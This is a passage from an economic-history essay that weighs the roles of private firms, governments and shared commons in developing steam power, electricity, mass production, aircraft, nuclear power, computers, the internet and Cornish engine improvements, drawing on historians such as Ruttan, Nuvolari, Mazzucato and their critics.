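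Historians disagree most sharply about Hornblower. In Nuvolari's account, Boulton and Watt refused to license their invention and heavily obstructed his work. Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), in *The Battle Over Patents*, reply that the firm took no legal action against Hornblower until 1799, eighteen years after he patented his engine. Until then, the firm collected royalties from many of his customers and feared that a court might strike down Watt's patent. Haber and Lamoreaux rely on archival research by Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*. Both accounts could be partly right if the firm refused licences to rival builders but took money from the mines that used their engines. Hornblower could then have gone on building, but his customers would have had to pay two inventors. The Hoover Institution programme that sponsored Haber and Lamoreaux's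 book and issued Bottomley's 2016 paper received unrestricted gifts from InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, all of which earn money from patents. This funding is a reason to check the archival work, though nobody in this dispute has shown that it is wrong.

Even a serious delay to steam looks very unlikely to have held up the Industrial Revolution by two decades, because steam added only modestly to British productivity before the 1830s, according to estimates by the economic historians G. N. von Tunzelmann and Nicholas Crafts. A smaller effect is plausible, since the royalties made rival engines more expensive and some builders probably waited.

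Boldrin and Levine also object that the extension could not encourage an invention that Watt had already made. But in 1775 Watt had hardly begun to sell engines, and *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* (Johnson 2016) recounts that he told Parliament he needed more money to improve his. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the business had broken even by 1783, the year the original patent would have expired. If that is right, Boulton would have had no reward for his risk by then, though he could still have profited from being first, as the firm did after 1800. Boldrin and Levine want more companies to compete, while their critics think that patents helped companies to invest, so neither side is arguing for a state engine works.

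### Edison and the electric companies

Companies led even more clearly in electricity. Ruttan, whose main subject is how much American industry owes to military spending, writes that the initial development of electric power took place "entirely within the private sector".

Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876. Two years later, investors including partners of the banker J. P. Morgan funded his plan for electric light. Other inventors were also working on lamps, and Joseph Swan was demonstrating one in England. Edison's team designed a whole system of generators, cables, meters and lamps that had to compete with gas on price. To keep costs down, they used a high-resistance filament, which needs less current for the same power. This allowed Edison to use thinner wires and so buy less copper, one of his largest costs.

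Edison's company opened the Pearl Street central station in New York in September 1882, with about 400 lamps and some 80 customers. Two years later it supplied around 500 customers and more than 10,000 lamps. But the station delivered direct current at about 110 volts, which it could not send economically much further than a mile. If a station sends 10,000 watts at 100 volts through a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm, the current is 100 amperes. The loss equals the square of the current times the resistance, so the wire wastes 1,000 watts. At 1,000 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the loss is only 10 watts. Customers could not safely use such high voltages at home, and engineers had no cheap way to lower the voltage of direct current, whereas a simple transformer could lower the voltage of alternating current.

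George Westinghouse's company began selling alternating-current systems in 1886 and soon bought Nikola Tesla's patents on a motor that could run on them. Edison campaigned publicly about the dangers of high voltage, and his allies pressed for legal limits on it, but they lost. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a rival that made alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, and in 1893 Westinghouse won the contract for the generators at Niagara Falls. This is one of the best historical examples of Hayek's discovery process. Edison was the most famous electrical inventor in the world, and a national electricity board in 1882 might well have put him in charge. But he backed the system that was worse for long distances, and competitors proved him wrong within about ten years.

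Edison was also a poor businessman who often quarrelled with his backers, as Haber and Lamoreaux point out, and he patented most when he stayed out of business. Other people built the large city networks. In Chicago, Edison's former secretary Samuel Insull took over a small company in 1892, bought up its rivals and built much bigger power stations. Lamps used most of their power in the evening, so he offered cheap rates to streetcar lines and factories that would use the same generators by day.

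Public bodies and charities also contributed. Much of the underlying science came from people such as Michael Faraday, who worked at the Royal Institution, a London charity, and published his results for anyone to use. Cities paid for electric street lighting, and some towns ran their own power stations. Companies also needed franchises, or permits to lay cables in public streets. Any owner would have needed this access, so franchises are mostly a background condition, but their terms could matter a great deal. In Britain, an Act of 1882 allowed local authorities to buy out electric companies after 21 years on terms that investors disliked. Few companies built anything, and in 1888 Parliament lengthened the period to 42 years. Some historians put more of the blame for Britain's slow start on cheap gas. In the United States, states began to set prices and obligations for electric companies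 from 1907, so many of the companies that completed the city networks were regulated monopolies. Ruttan's "entirely" is more accurate for the invention and early development of electric power than for its deployment.

### Why factories took forty years

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), an article about why computers had not yet raised productivity.

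A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and they had to place each machine where a belt could reach it. The shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the rest.

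This often required a new factory, and an owner with a sound old one had good reason to wait. Engineers and architects needed time to learn the new layouts. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and David dates the important fall in its real price to the years after 1914–17, when state-regulated regional utilities were supplying more of the power. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of that acceleration. This is a correlation across industries, so it may partly reflect managers who were modernising everything at once.

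The delay fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, in which users have to invent their own applications before a general-purpose technology pays off. Thousands of manufacturers had to redesign their factories, mostly with their own money and without a common plan. That is strong evidence that companies are good at deploying such technologies. But this evidence is about the companies that used electricity, and a factory owner who wants cheap, reliable power has little reason to care whether a company or a city generates it. The historical record also doesn't show whether forty years was too slow. Some of the waiting made sense, because replacing a good building early is expensive for society as well as for its owner.

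### Ford and the public armories

Henry Ford's factory at Highland Park, near Detroit, used electric motors in this way, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Lipsey and his colleagues include mass production in the longer list of general-purpose technologies they prefer, although it is a method of organising work rather than a device.

David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) describes how Ford developed the moving assembly line. In 1913 Ford's engineers tried one for the magneto, a part that supplied the engine's spark. One worker had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. Splitting the job among 29 workers along a line cut the labour to about 13 minutes, and later changes cut it to 5. The engineers then did the same for the chassis, the frame on which workers assembled the car, and reduced the labour from about twelve and a half hours to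 about an hour and a half. The price of a Model T touring car fell from $850 in 1908 to $360 in 1916, while prices in general were rising, and yearly sales went from about 6,000 to about 577,000. Many workers hated the new jobs. So many quit in 1913 that Ford had to hire several times as many people as he employed, and in 1914 he roughly doubled pay to $5 a day for those who qualified.

Ford did this despite George Selden's patent on gasoline cars in general. An association of manufacturers used the patent to collect royalties and decide who could join the industry. Ford refused to pay, lost in court in 1909 and won on appeal in 1911.

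The assembly line depended on interchangeable parts, because a moving line would stop if workers had to file each piece until it fitted. The American government had a large part in inventing them. Ruttan writes that in 1794 President Washington was unhappy with the poor performance and corruption of private gun contractors, and Congress agreed to set up public armories. The armory at Harpers Ferry was the first to develop guns with interchangeable parts, and the one at Springfield became an important source of machines for working wood and metal. But John Hall, who made the interchangeable rifles at Harpers Ferry, was a private inventor under government contract. Such guns cost more than hand-fitted ones at first, but the army was willing to pay because it wanted weapons that soldiers could repair with spare parts. Mechanics later took the methods to private makers of sewing machines and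 bicycles.

The armories are therefore evidence against the claim that companies led at every stage, but they are much weaker evidence about Ford's achievement, which came more than eighty years after Hall's rifles. Private demand for interchangeable parts was also slow to develop. Hounshell shows that Singer became the leading maker of sewing machines while its workers still fitted parts by hand. And Ford's engineers took ideas from flour mills and meatpacking plants, whose methods did not come from the army.

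Roads were mostly public as well, but when the Model T appeared, fewer than one in ten miles of American rural road had a proper surface, so Ford built the car high and sturdy enough for rough roads. Large-scale federal funding for roads began only in 1916, when Americans already owned more than three million cars. Road building followed the spread of cars at least as much as it led to it, although cars would later have spread much more slowly without better roads.

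### The companies that failed and the alternatives nobody tried

People still tell these stories because the companies succeeded. Watt's first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt before the engine earned anything. After his success with electric light, Edison lost a fortune on a plant to process low-grade iron ore. Ford's first car company closed after making only a few vehicles, and he soon left his second. By the economist Steven Klepper's count, the United States had 274 car makers in 1909, and only a few dozen were left twenty years later.

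A list of successes can distort a comparison between institutions. Suppose that 500 companies and 10 public workshops try to build a car, and that 5 companies and 1 workshop succeed. Counting only the successes gives five companies for every workshop, even though the workshops' success rate was ten times as high. The same bias can make governments look better than they are, if people remember Harpers Ferry and forget public projects that failed. Even success rates would not be enough for a fair comparison, because the attempts may differ in cost and difficulty.

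Historians can find some of the failed companies missing from the record by searching old trade directories, as Klepper did, but alternatives that nobody tried left no such records. If Edison had never worked on the light bulb, people would probably have had one within a few years, because Swan was so close. It is much harder to say how a well-funded public electricity laboratory would have done in 1880, because no government set one up.

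## Aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet: technologies that governments paid for

By the mid-1950s the American government was paying for more than half of the country's research and development, mostly for the armed forces. The technologies of that period are therefore a much better test of public funding than steam or electricity. The economist Vernon Ruttan gave the military little attention in a 2001 book, but later decided that he had overlooked something obvious. In a 2006 lecture, he argues that defence research and procurement drove six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors (the materials in transistors and chips), the internet and satellites. His book of the same year treats computers and semiconductors as one case and adds the interchangeable gun parts of the public armories.

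Ruttan gives procurement most of the credit, because large early orders let manufacturers learn to produce at lower cost. He thinks that without military money, commercial versions of most of these technologies would have arrived much later, and nuclear power would not have arrived at all.

### Aircraft and the public wind tunnels

The Wright brothers paid for their own aeroplane, which first flew in December 1903. The War Department had given Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution $50,000 to build a flying machine, which crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' flight. Ruttan accepts in his book that private inventors led at this stage.

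Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, which soon had its own laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia. Its engineers built wind tunnels, including one in 1931 that could hold a whole aircraft. They also designed a streamlined engine cover that cut drag by 60 percent and made one airliner 14 percent faster. Ruttan (2005), in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, writes that NACA's engineers tested and improved every American aircraft that served in the Second World War, and that their advances cost remarkably little.

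NACA is the clearest success among Ruttan's cases for a state agency that did the work itself. Most aircraft makers were small firms with unsteady sales that could not afford much research of their own, and all of them could use NACA's results. Arrow expected companies to neglect this kind of research. Charities could also fund such laboratories. A Guggenheim family fund endowed one at the California Institute of Technology, and Alex Roland's history of NACA reports that Californian manufacturers preferred it to NACA's. NACA also concluded in 1923 that jet engines would burn too much fuel, and it showed little interest in them until the Second World War. Frank Whittle built his first jet engine in Britain with money from private investors after the Air Ministry had turned him down, and Hans von Ohain built his for the German manufacturer Heinkel.

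Military orders mattered more for the jet airliner. Boeing's engineers began to consider one in the late 1940s but doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing it. In Ruttan's account, an Air Force contract for a tanker to refuel bombers in flight solved this problem, because Boeing could use much of the same work for the 707 airliner. Boeing still took a considerable risk by spending about $16 million of its own money on a prototype, which flew in July 1954, a few weeks before the Air Force ordered its first tankers. In 1965 Boeing lost a competition to build a large military transport, but used its design work for the bid as the starting point for the 747.

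### Nuclear power

Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in 1938. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the nuclear industry, speculated that without the threat of war their discovery would have interested mainly academics, and that engineers would have built only small reactors to make isotopes for medicine and industry. In fact, the American government spent enormous sums on the atomic bomb, including plants to enrich uranium, and then on reactors for submarines. Ruttan finds it very hard to imagine that anyone would have paid for all this in peacetime.

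The navy's needs also shaped the civilian industry. In 1950 it chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and that decision led to the country's first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Seven prototype plants with different cooling systems and materials were running by 1962. But experiments on power reactors had ended by the middle of the decade, and the industry settled on two water-cooled designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric. The economists Robin Cowan and Brian Arthur see this as path dependence, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse because everyone gains experience with it. The navy's choice may have been wrong for power stations, which don't need a reactor as compact as a submarine's.

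Construction costs then quadrupled, after inflation, in little more than a decade. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. This failure is hard to assign to one kind of institution, because the government had paid for the early technology, private manufacturers designed the plants, and mostly private, regulated utilities ordered them. Ruttan criticises the utilities for assuming that a reactor was just another way to boil water, and so doing little nuclear research of their own. In France, a state-owned utility built more than fifty reactors in about two decades, at first under licence from Westinghouse. Costs rose there too, though less steeply. Nuclear plants still supply about two-thirds of France's electricity.

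Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, also doubts that nuclear power is a general-purpose technology. It supplied 20 percent of American electricity and 8 percent of the country's energy in 2004, and its users could have got the same electricity from coal. If Brauer is right, nuclear power is the case that matters least to Ruttan's argument, although it is also the one where Ruttan is most confident about what would have happened without the military.

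### Computers and chips

John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania. The army paid for it because it wanted to calculate the paths of shells. The machine's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Eckert and Mauchly then founded a company, but they soon sold it to Remington Rand, an office-equipment maker. Remington Rand's lack of enthusiasm for commercial computers disappointed them, and other office-equipment firms were just as cautious.

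IBM entered the computer market because of the Korean War. It developed a machine called the Defense Calculator, renamed it the 701 and delivered the first one outside the company to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. The Air Force followed with a larger project, SAGE, a system to take in radar data, pick out hostile aircraft and direct interceptors toward them. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the design, and IBM built 54 computers for it by Ruttan's count. IBM learned to mass-produce a new kind of memory and to link computers over telephone lines, and it used this experience in a reservation system for American Airlines.

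By the 1960s IBM no longer needed a military customer before developing a new computer. It was making six lines of computers that could not run each other's programs, and competitors were gaining on it. In 1964 it announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that all used the same instructions. The project cost about $5 billion, and its failure could have ruined the company. The 360 became the industry's standard for more than a decade. A government would probably not have taken this risk, because it had little reason to care whether a bank could move its programs to a bigger computer.

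John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor, a small switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in December 1947. They worked in a research group under William Shockley. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, the regulated telephone monopoly, so telephone customers largely funded the research. By 1953 the army's Signal Corps was funding about half of transistor development at Bell Labs. It also paid for a large transistor factory for AT&T's manufacturing arm and subsidised others at companies such as General Electric and RCA.

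Ruttan states that defence accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales as late as 1960. John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry, a standard source, puts the share that year at just under half. By either estimate, the military was the most important customer. It was at first the only buyer of integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. According to Tilton, the defence share of integrated circuit purchases fell from 100 percent in 1962 to 37 percent in 1968, while the average price fell from $50 to $2.33.

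The military was much less successful at choosing which research to support. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959 with their companies' money. At the time, the Signal Corps was paying RCA to develop stacks of tiny separate parts, and the Air Force was paying Westinghouse to develop "molecular electronics". Neither approach led to much. But once the chips from Texas Instruments and Fairchild worked, the designers of missiles and spacecraft bought them at prices that few private customers would have paid.

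The terms of these purchases also helped competition. The armed forces did not want to depend on one company, so they pressed chip makers to share their designs with a second supplier. This spread knowledge to new firms, as did a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its existing patents. Military customers had much less to do with the microprocessor, which Intel developed for a Japanese calculator company.

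### Satellites and a failed privatisation

Satellites depended on rockets that the armed forces and NASA had paid for, though Bell Labs used its own money to develop an early communications satellite, launched in 1962. Companies soon did well in communications because broadcasters and telephone companies were ready to pay. NASA had also launched the Landsat satellites, starting in 1972, to photograph the earth's surface, but few private customers wanted the pictures, so it was much harder to find a company that could run the system. In 1985 the government handed Landsat to a joint venture of Hughes and RCA. The venture raised the price of an image from $400 to $4,000, more than many researchers could pay, and still couldn't afford to keep the system going.

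Congress reversed the policy in 1992. Use of the images rose many times over after the government made them free in 2008. This supports Arrow's warning about charging for information that costs almost nothing to copy.

### The internet

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) wanted the researchers it funded to share expensive computers. Joseph Licklider, who ran its computing office in the early 1960s, had promoted the idea, and his successors hired Lawrence Roberts from MIT to build a network. It would use packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces that can take different routes and are reassembled at the other end. Several university researchers did not want to connect their machines, but Roberts could insist because ARPA paid for their work.

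The private firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) won the contract for the computers that would direct the packets and delivered the first about nine months later, in 1969. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, credits this step to Cisco, which was founded only in 1984. His broader point, that a private company built the equipment, still holds for BBN. AT&T owned the lines and leased them to ARPA, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Is Uncle Sam Really The Greatest Entrepreneur Of All Time?* points out. After a successful public demonstration in 1972, ARPA tried to interest AT&T in taking over the network, but the company declined.

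The Benton Institute's *Myths of the Internet* reports the economist Shane Greenstein's view that the government wanted ARPA's network to be robust, but that surviving a nuclear war was not its purpose. In *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, Greenstein also rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project, because nobody began with a specification. ARPA's managers chose talented researchers, gave them a lot of money and asked them to share what they learned. The researchers used the network every day, so they quickly found out which ideas worked. More than fifty people made important contributions to email. Robert Kahn, one of the network's designers, said ARPA would never have funded email for its own sake.

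Building the network cost a modest amount. ARPA's computing office spent no more than about $500 million on all its projects between 1963 and 1986. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for civilian research and took over part of the network in 1985, spent about $200 million on it in the following decade. Together, the two agencies therefore spent less than $700 million on the network, although universities also paid for much of their own equipment. Americans paid internet providers $39 billion in 2006 alone, but much of that went on cables and equipment that companies had to install, so the comparison makes the agencies look more economical than they were.

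Public control also held the network back. ARPA restricted who could connect, which prompted outsiders to start their own networks, and the NSF allowed traffic only for research and education. Few people could therefore experiment with commerce or learn what businesses would pay for. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's network, concluded in the late 1980s that companies could operate it at least as well. Greenstein stresses that the transfer to companies would not have happened without years of work by officials. Regulators had also broken up AT&T in 1984, so no single telephone company could control access.

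After the NSF left the field to companies in 1995, they tried thousands of ideas, helped by the World Wide Web, which a European public laboratory had released for free. Many of the companies failed in the crash of 2000 and 2001, but the share of American households online rose from 18.6 percent in 1997 to 73.1 percent in 2006. Thierer is right to credit this part of the internet's history to freedom to experiment, but it began after a quarter of a century of public funding.

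### The Soviet and French networks

The Soviet Union also had excellent engineers and a government willing to spend heavily on technology. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a computer network to help run the planned economy. His plan, known as OGAS, called for a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local ones. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over at least 15 years.

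Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) attributes the plan's failure mainly to rivalry between ministries. The statistical administration wanted to keep control of economic data, and the finance minister opposed the scheme. In 1970 the Politburo approved only a much smaller version, and ministries went on building separate systems that mostly could not exchange information. The technology was within reach, since the Soviet military had its own computer networks for air defence. ARPA's task was much easier, because it began by linking a few research computers and did not threaten anyone's power over the economy. Glushkov had no one to turn to when the ministries refused, while American researchers who could not join ARPA's network could start another.

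France did better. In 1982 its state telephone administration began giving subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, which replaced the printed telephone directory. People soon used it to book trains, check their bank accounts and chat with strangers. Private companies ran most of the services on their own computers. The administration charged users by the minute through the telephone bill and passed roughly two-thirds of the money to the company that ran the service. By the mid-1990s Minitel had more than 6 million terminals and over 20,000 services. In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder had closed a similar service, Viewtron, in 1986 after losing about $50 million.

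But the administration controlled the terminals, the billing and the terms on which companies could join, and the terminals changed little while personal computers improved every year. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back the internet in France. French households did adopt the internet later than their neighbours, although they caught up, and Minitel closed in 2012. The government had also stopped funding Cyclades, a French research network whose design influenced the internet's, in the 1970s, while the telephone administration built its own network. The state monopoly brought online services to ordinary people about a decade before American companies did, but then struggled to move to something better.

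### The state as entrepreneur

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato uses Ruttan's cases, among others, to argue that besides correcting market failures, the state takes the early risks that private investors avoid, chooses directions for research and creates new markets. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that governments paid for. Simison (2020), in *Economics Agitator*, reports that she also wants the public to share in the rewards, for example through equity stakes in companies that receive government money. This makes her argument relevant to the dispute of 2026.

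Mingardi objects that many of these results were lucky accidents. The touchscreen company FingerWorks, for instance, grew out of Wayne Westerman's doctoral work at the University of Delaware. A National Science Foundation scholarship partly paid for that work, but nobody at the foundation was planning a telephone. Econlib's *did darpe invent the internet* quotes an early user of the network who recalls that neither the researchers nor the agency imagined today's internet, because if they had, they would not have assumed that users could trust each other.

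Mazzucato replies that governments have often followed hunches, citing their funding of satellite positioning long before it had commercial uses. This is good evidence that officials can take risks, but satellite positioning was meant to guide ships, aircraft and weapons. Mingardi is right that such cases do not show officials choosing commercial winners. But the lack of a plan is a weak reason to deny the funder credit. Hayek did not expect companies to foresee their successes either, and ARPA's managers likewise spread their money over many independent groups. Some of the projects, including research on artificial intelligence, disappointed people for decades.

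Economists also complain that this history leaves out costs. Higgs, in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, finds that Ruttan never works out what the government's spending returned overall. Suppose that a missile programme costs $10 billion and leads to commercial products worth $4 billion. It is worth doing only if the missiles themselves are worth at least $6 billion, and they have no market price to check that against. Ruttan concedes that the programmes were "inordinately expensive" and that hardly anyone has compared their costs with their benefits. The programmes also employed engineers who could have been working on something else. Economists have separately tried to estimate the returns to defence research statistically.

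Military research alone does not guarantee growth. In the 1970s, according to figures Mingardi cites from Mazzucato's book, the Soviet Union spent about 4 percent of its national income on research and Japan spent 2.5 percent. More than 70 percent of the Soviet research money went to the military and space, compared with less than 2 percent in Japan, whose economy grew much faster. Mazzucato attributes Japan's faster growth to research that was spread more widely and linked to industry. Mingardi thinks the main reason was that Japanese companies had to sell to consumers.

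Boudreaux argues in *Mission Impossible* that governments are also bad at stopping failing projects. Britain and France spent more than $2 billion on the supersonic airliner Concorde, which never covered its costs, whereas Boeing gave up its own supersonic aircraft in 1971 because, he says, it could see that the aircraft would not make money. But the American government was paying most of the cost of Boeing's project too, and the project ended because Congress refused to keep funding it. The comparison shows that one legislature stopped a bad project sooner than two other governments did. It is weak evidence that companies are better at stopping such projects, although Boeing did not think the aircraft was worth finishing with its own money.

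The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Higgs suspects that Ruttan picked his six because he knew the government had been important in them, and Brauer points to failures such as the space-based missile defence of the 1980s, which had produced no general-purpose technology. Mingardi adds that Mazzucato relies almost entirely on the United States in the twentieth century, although Britain industrialised with very little public research. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), McCloskey and Mingardi attribute modern wealth to human ingenuity freed from state direction. A review on the website of the book's publisher, AIER, repeats their point that a state which spends a third to a half of national income will inevitably have some successes.

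These criticisms are fair, and they apply equally to lists of great companies. A neutral list is also hard to find. Brauer suggests that Ruttan could have studied other technologies instead, including the shipping container, modern drugs and American farming. The container was mainly a private achievement. But American farming benefited greatly from public research stations, and many drugs began with publicly funded biology, so including farming and drugs would support Ruttan's view of government in general but weaken his emphasis on the military.

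### Would they have come anyway?

Brauer mainly argues that similar technologies would have appeared without the military. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in Iowa and Konrad Zuse in Berlin both had digital computers working by about 1941. He argues that Licklider would have pursued his ideas without ARPA, and that scientists would still have wanted to connect their computers. Brauer also suspects that military money diverted talent and kept inferior designs in use. Zeppelins had carried about 40,000 people by 1914, and he wonders whether passengers might be flying in airships today if armies had not preferred aeroplanes.

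The airship example is unconvincing, because airlines had their own good reasons to prefer aircraft that flew more than twice as fast. The early computers are better evidence, although they don't support the case for private companies. Atanasoff worked at a public college with a grant from a private foundation, and he abandoned his machine in 1942 to do war work for the navy, which fits Brauer's suspicion about diverted talent. Zuse began with his own and his family's money but received some support from a German aviation research institute.

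J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, built a computer called LEO for its own offices and was using it to value bakery goods by late 1951, before IBM had delivered its first 701. This is the best sign that companies could have developed computers on their own, but Lyons copied much of the design from a machine at Cambridge University, whose builders had learned from the American army's projects. The example suggests that private demand for computers existed early, and that companies were ready to act on it once someone else had shown how to build one.

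Ruttan claims less about what would have happened without military support than his critics sometimes imply. He cites the historians of computing Paul Edwards and Kenneth Flamm for the view that this support advanced the computer by at least a decade. Office and personal computers helped American productivity recover in the 1990s, so he concludes that without military support the recovery would not have come until at least the start of this century. The decade is an expert judgement that nobody can measure. It would be too high an estimate if companies such as Lyons would have moved faster without military competition for engineers. If companies would have refused to buy the expensive, unreliable early computers, the estimate would be too low.

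Without ARPA, a substitute for the internet would probably have come from another government or from companies. Public researchers in Britain and France were working on packet switching at about the same time as ARPA, so another government might well have built such a network. Companies had designs too, including one that IBM sold from 1974, but they had little reason to make their networks work with rivals' machines. Nintil's *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* reasonably concludes that the internet would have come without ARPA, only later. Mises Daily, a free-market publication, accepts that public money created the network but doubts that it was worth the cost. A purely private version might have been a set of separate paid services, as Minitel would have been if several companies had run it.

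### Who paid and who did the work

Much of the disagreement comes from counting funders and performers as if they were the same.

| Technology | Invention | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Private inventors, mostly with their own money | A public laboratory, and companies with military orders | Airlines, with early help from airmail payments |
| Nuclear power | Scientists in universities and public institutes | Government laboratories and contractors, with public money | Mostly private utilities in the United States, a state utility in France |
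| Computers | Universities, mainly for the military | Companies and universities, largely with military money | Companies, with their own money |
| Transistors and chips | Companies, with their own money | Companies, with military grants and orders | Companies |
| Satellites | Military teams and contractors | NASA, the armed forces and companies | Companies for communications, public agencies for mapping |
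| Internet | Researchers with public grants | Universities and contractors, with public money | Companies and their customers |

These technologies do not show that companies would have paid for the early work on their own. Boeing worried about the cost of a jet airliner, most office-equipment makers held back from computers, and AT&T turned down the network. The last column does support the case for companies, as do the many contractors in the column before it. The evidence therefore fits the stage version of the claim about companies well but contradicts the sweeping version.

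Governments deserve credit for the funding and, in a few cases such as NACA's wind tunnels, for the work as well. But they usually hired companies and universities that wanted the next contract or grant. Sanders, Stam and Thurik (2024), in *The Entrepreneurial State Cannot Deliver Without an Entrepreneurial Society*, accept Mazzucato's facts but point out that the Soviet space programme, which led at first, brought far fewer benefits to civilians than the American one. They attribute this to Americans' freedom to start businesses with what they had learned. They oppose taxing successful innovators to recover the public's investment, but they also don't want companies to keep others from using knowledge that the public has paid for.

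A funder can influence what happens later without owning the company. The military did so by requiring a second supplier of chips, and ARPA did so by making researchers share their results. The American government rarely relied on shares in the companies it paid, so these six technologies are good evidence for public funding with conditions but offer almost no evidence about public shareholding.

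## Inventions developed or shared in common

Some inventors have shared what they knew without a funder such as ARPA requiring it, and some owners have given up their rights or lost them in a legal settlement. The knowledge then became a commons, but someone, often a company, still had to do the work and pay for it. These cases are better evidence on whether inventors need exclusive control of their inventions than on whether society needs companies.

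### The Cornish engine reports

In 1811, after Cornish mines had neglected their steam engines for a decade, a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on how well each engine worked. They put Joel Lean, a respected colleague, in charge, and his family continued *Lean's Engine Reporter* for most of the century. For each engine, Lean listed the size of the cylinder, the load, the number and length of the strokes, and the coal it burned. He then calculated its duty, or fuel efficiency, as the number of pounds it lifted one foot per bushel of coal. An engine that lifted 60,000 pounds by 8 feet at each stroke and made 200,000 strokes on 3,000 bushels had a duty of 32 million.

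In 1798 Watt inspected a Cornish engine with a duty of 27 million and declared it perfect. The 21 engines in the reports averaged 19.3 million in 1812. By 1838 the average for 61 engines was 48.7 million, so a typical engine needed about 60 percent less coal for the same work, and the best engine reached 84 million. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates the rapid improvement to 1811–46, after which Cornish engineers ran into diminishing returns. They had raised the steam pressure, let the steam expand further in the cylinder, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. They made these changes in so many small steps that people at the time could not say who deserved the credit.

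The reports probably explain only part of the gain. In 1812, just as the reports were starting, Richard Trevithick built the high-pressure engine that became the standard Cornish design, and a mining boom gave engineers many new engines to experiment with. Some early gains were also a recovery from neglect. One Boulton and Watt engine's duty rose from 16 to 32 million within three years of its first report, but most of that rise only brought it back to the level of Watt's best engines. Most of Britain kept Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s, even though anyone could copy Trevithick's unpatented engine. That suggests the reports mattered, but coal was also much cheaper in the northern factory towns, so engineers there had less reason to save it.

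The historian Bridget Howard suspects that the reports began as a way to promote Arthur Woolf's engines. Nuvolari replies in his 2004 thesis, *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, that Woolf's rivals relied on the figures too. In 1825 a mine ordered one engine of Woolf's design and one of a simpler design to compare them. The Leans reported the same duty for both, so mines chose the simpler one, which cost less to build. Woolf is unlikely to have allowed that result if he had controlled the numbers.

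### Why rivals shared, and when they stopped

Cornish engineers had no reliable theory to work from. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, but the best engines in Cornwall were achieving about twice that. Designers had to learn by comparing engines, and a single mine had too few for them to learn much.

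The mines' financing also helped. A mine normally had 64 shares, and investors tended to hold shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine cut its coal bill. The mines hired independent engineers for one job at a time, and an engineer whose engine did well in the reports could expect more work. Nuvolari adds that Watt's patent had left the mines hostile to patents in general. When Woolf offered his patented engine for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done, most mines waited for the patent to expire in 1818. Cornish engineers, including Woolf, took out 12 of Britain's 128 steam patents up to 1812, but only 9 of the 1,007 from 1813 to 1852. Much of this matches Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons, since the engineers formed a small local community and Lean acted as their monitor.

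Sharing did not ruin the mines' profits. Dolcoath, a mine that often reported on its engines, received about £45,000 from its investors between 1811 and 1895 and paid them about £905,000 in dividends. Investors in another mine, Cook's Kitchen, got back only a sixth of what they put in, so publishing did not guarantee profits. *Diffusing New Technology Without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) explains why a company might help its rivals. While a new technology is still replacing an old one, its users compete mainly with users of the old one, and the old one keeps prices high enough for all of them to profit. Cornish mines also could not take each other's ore, however cheaply they pumped.

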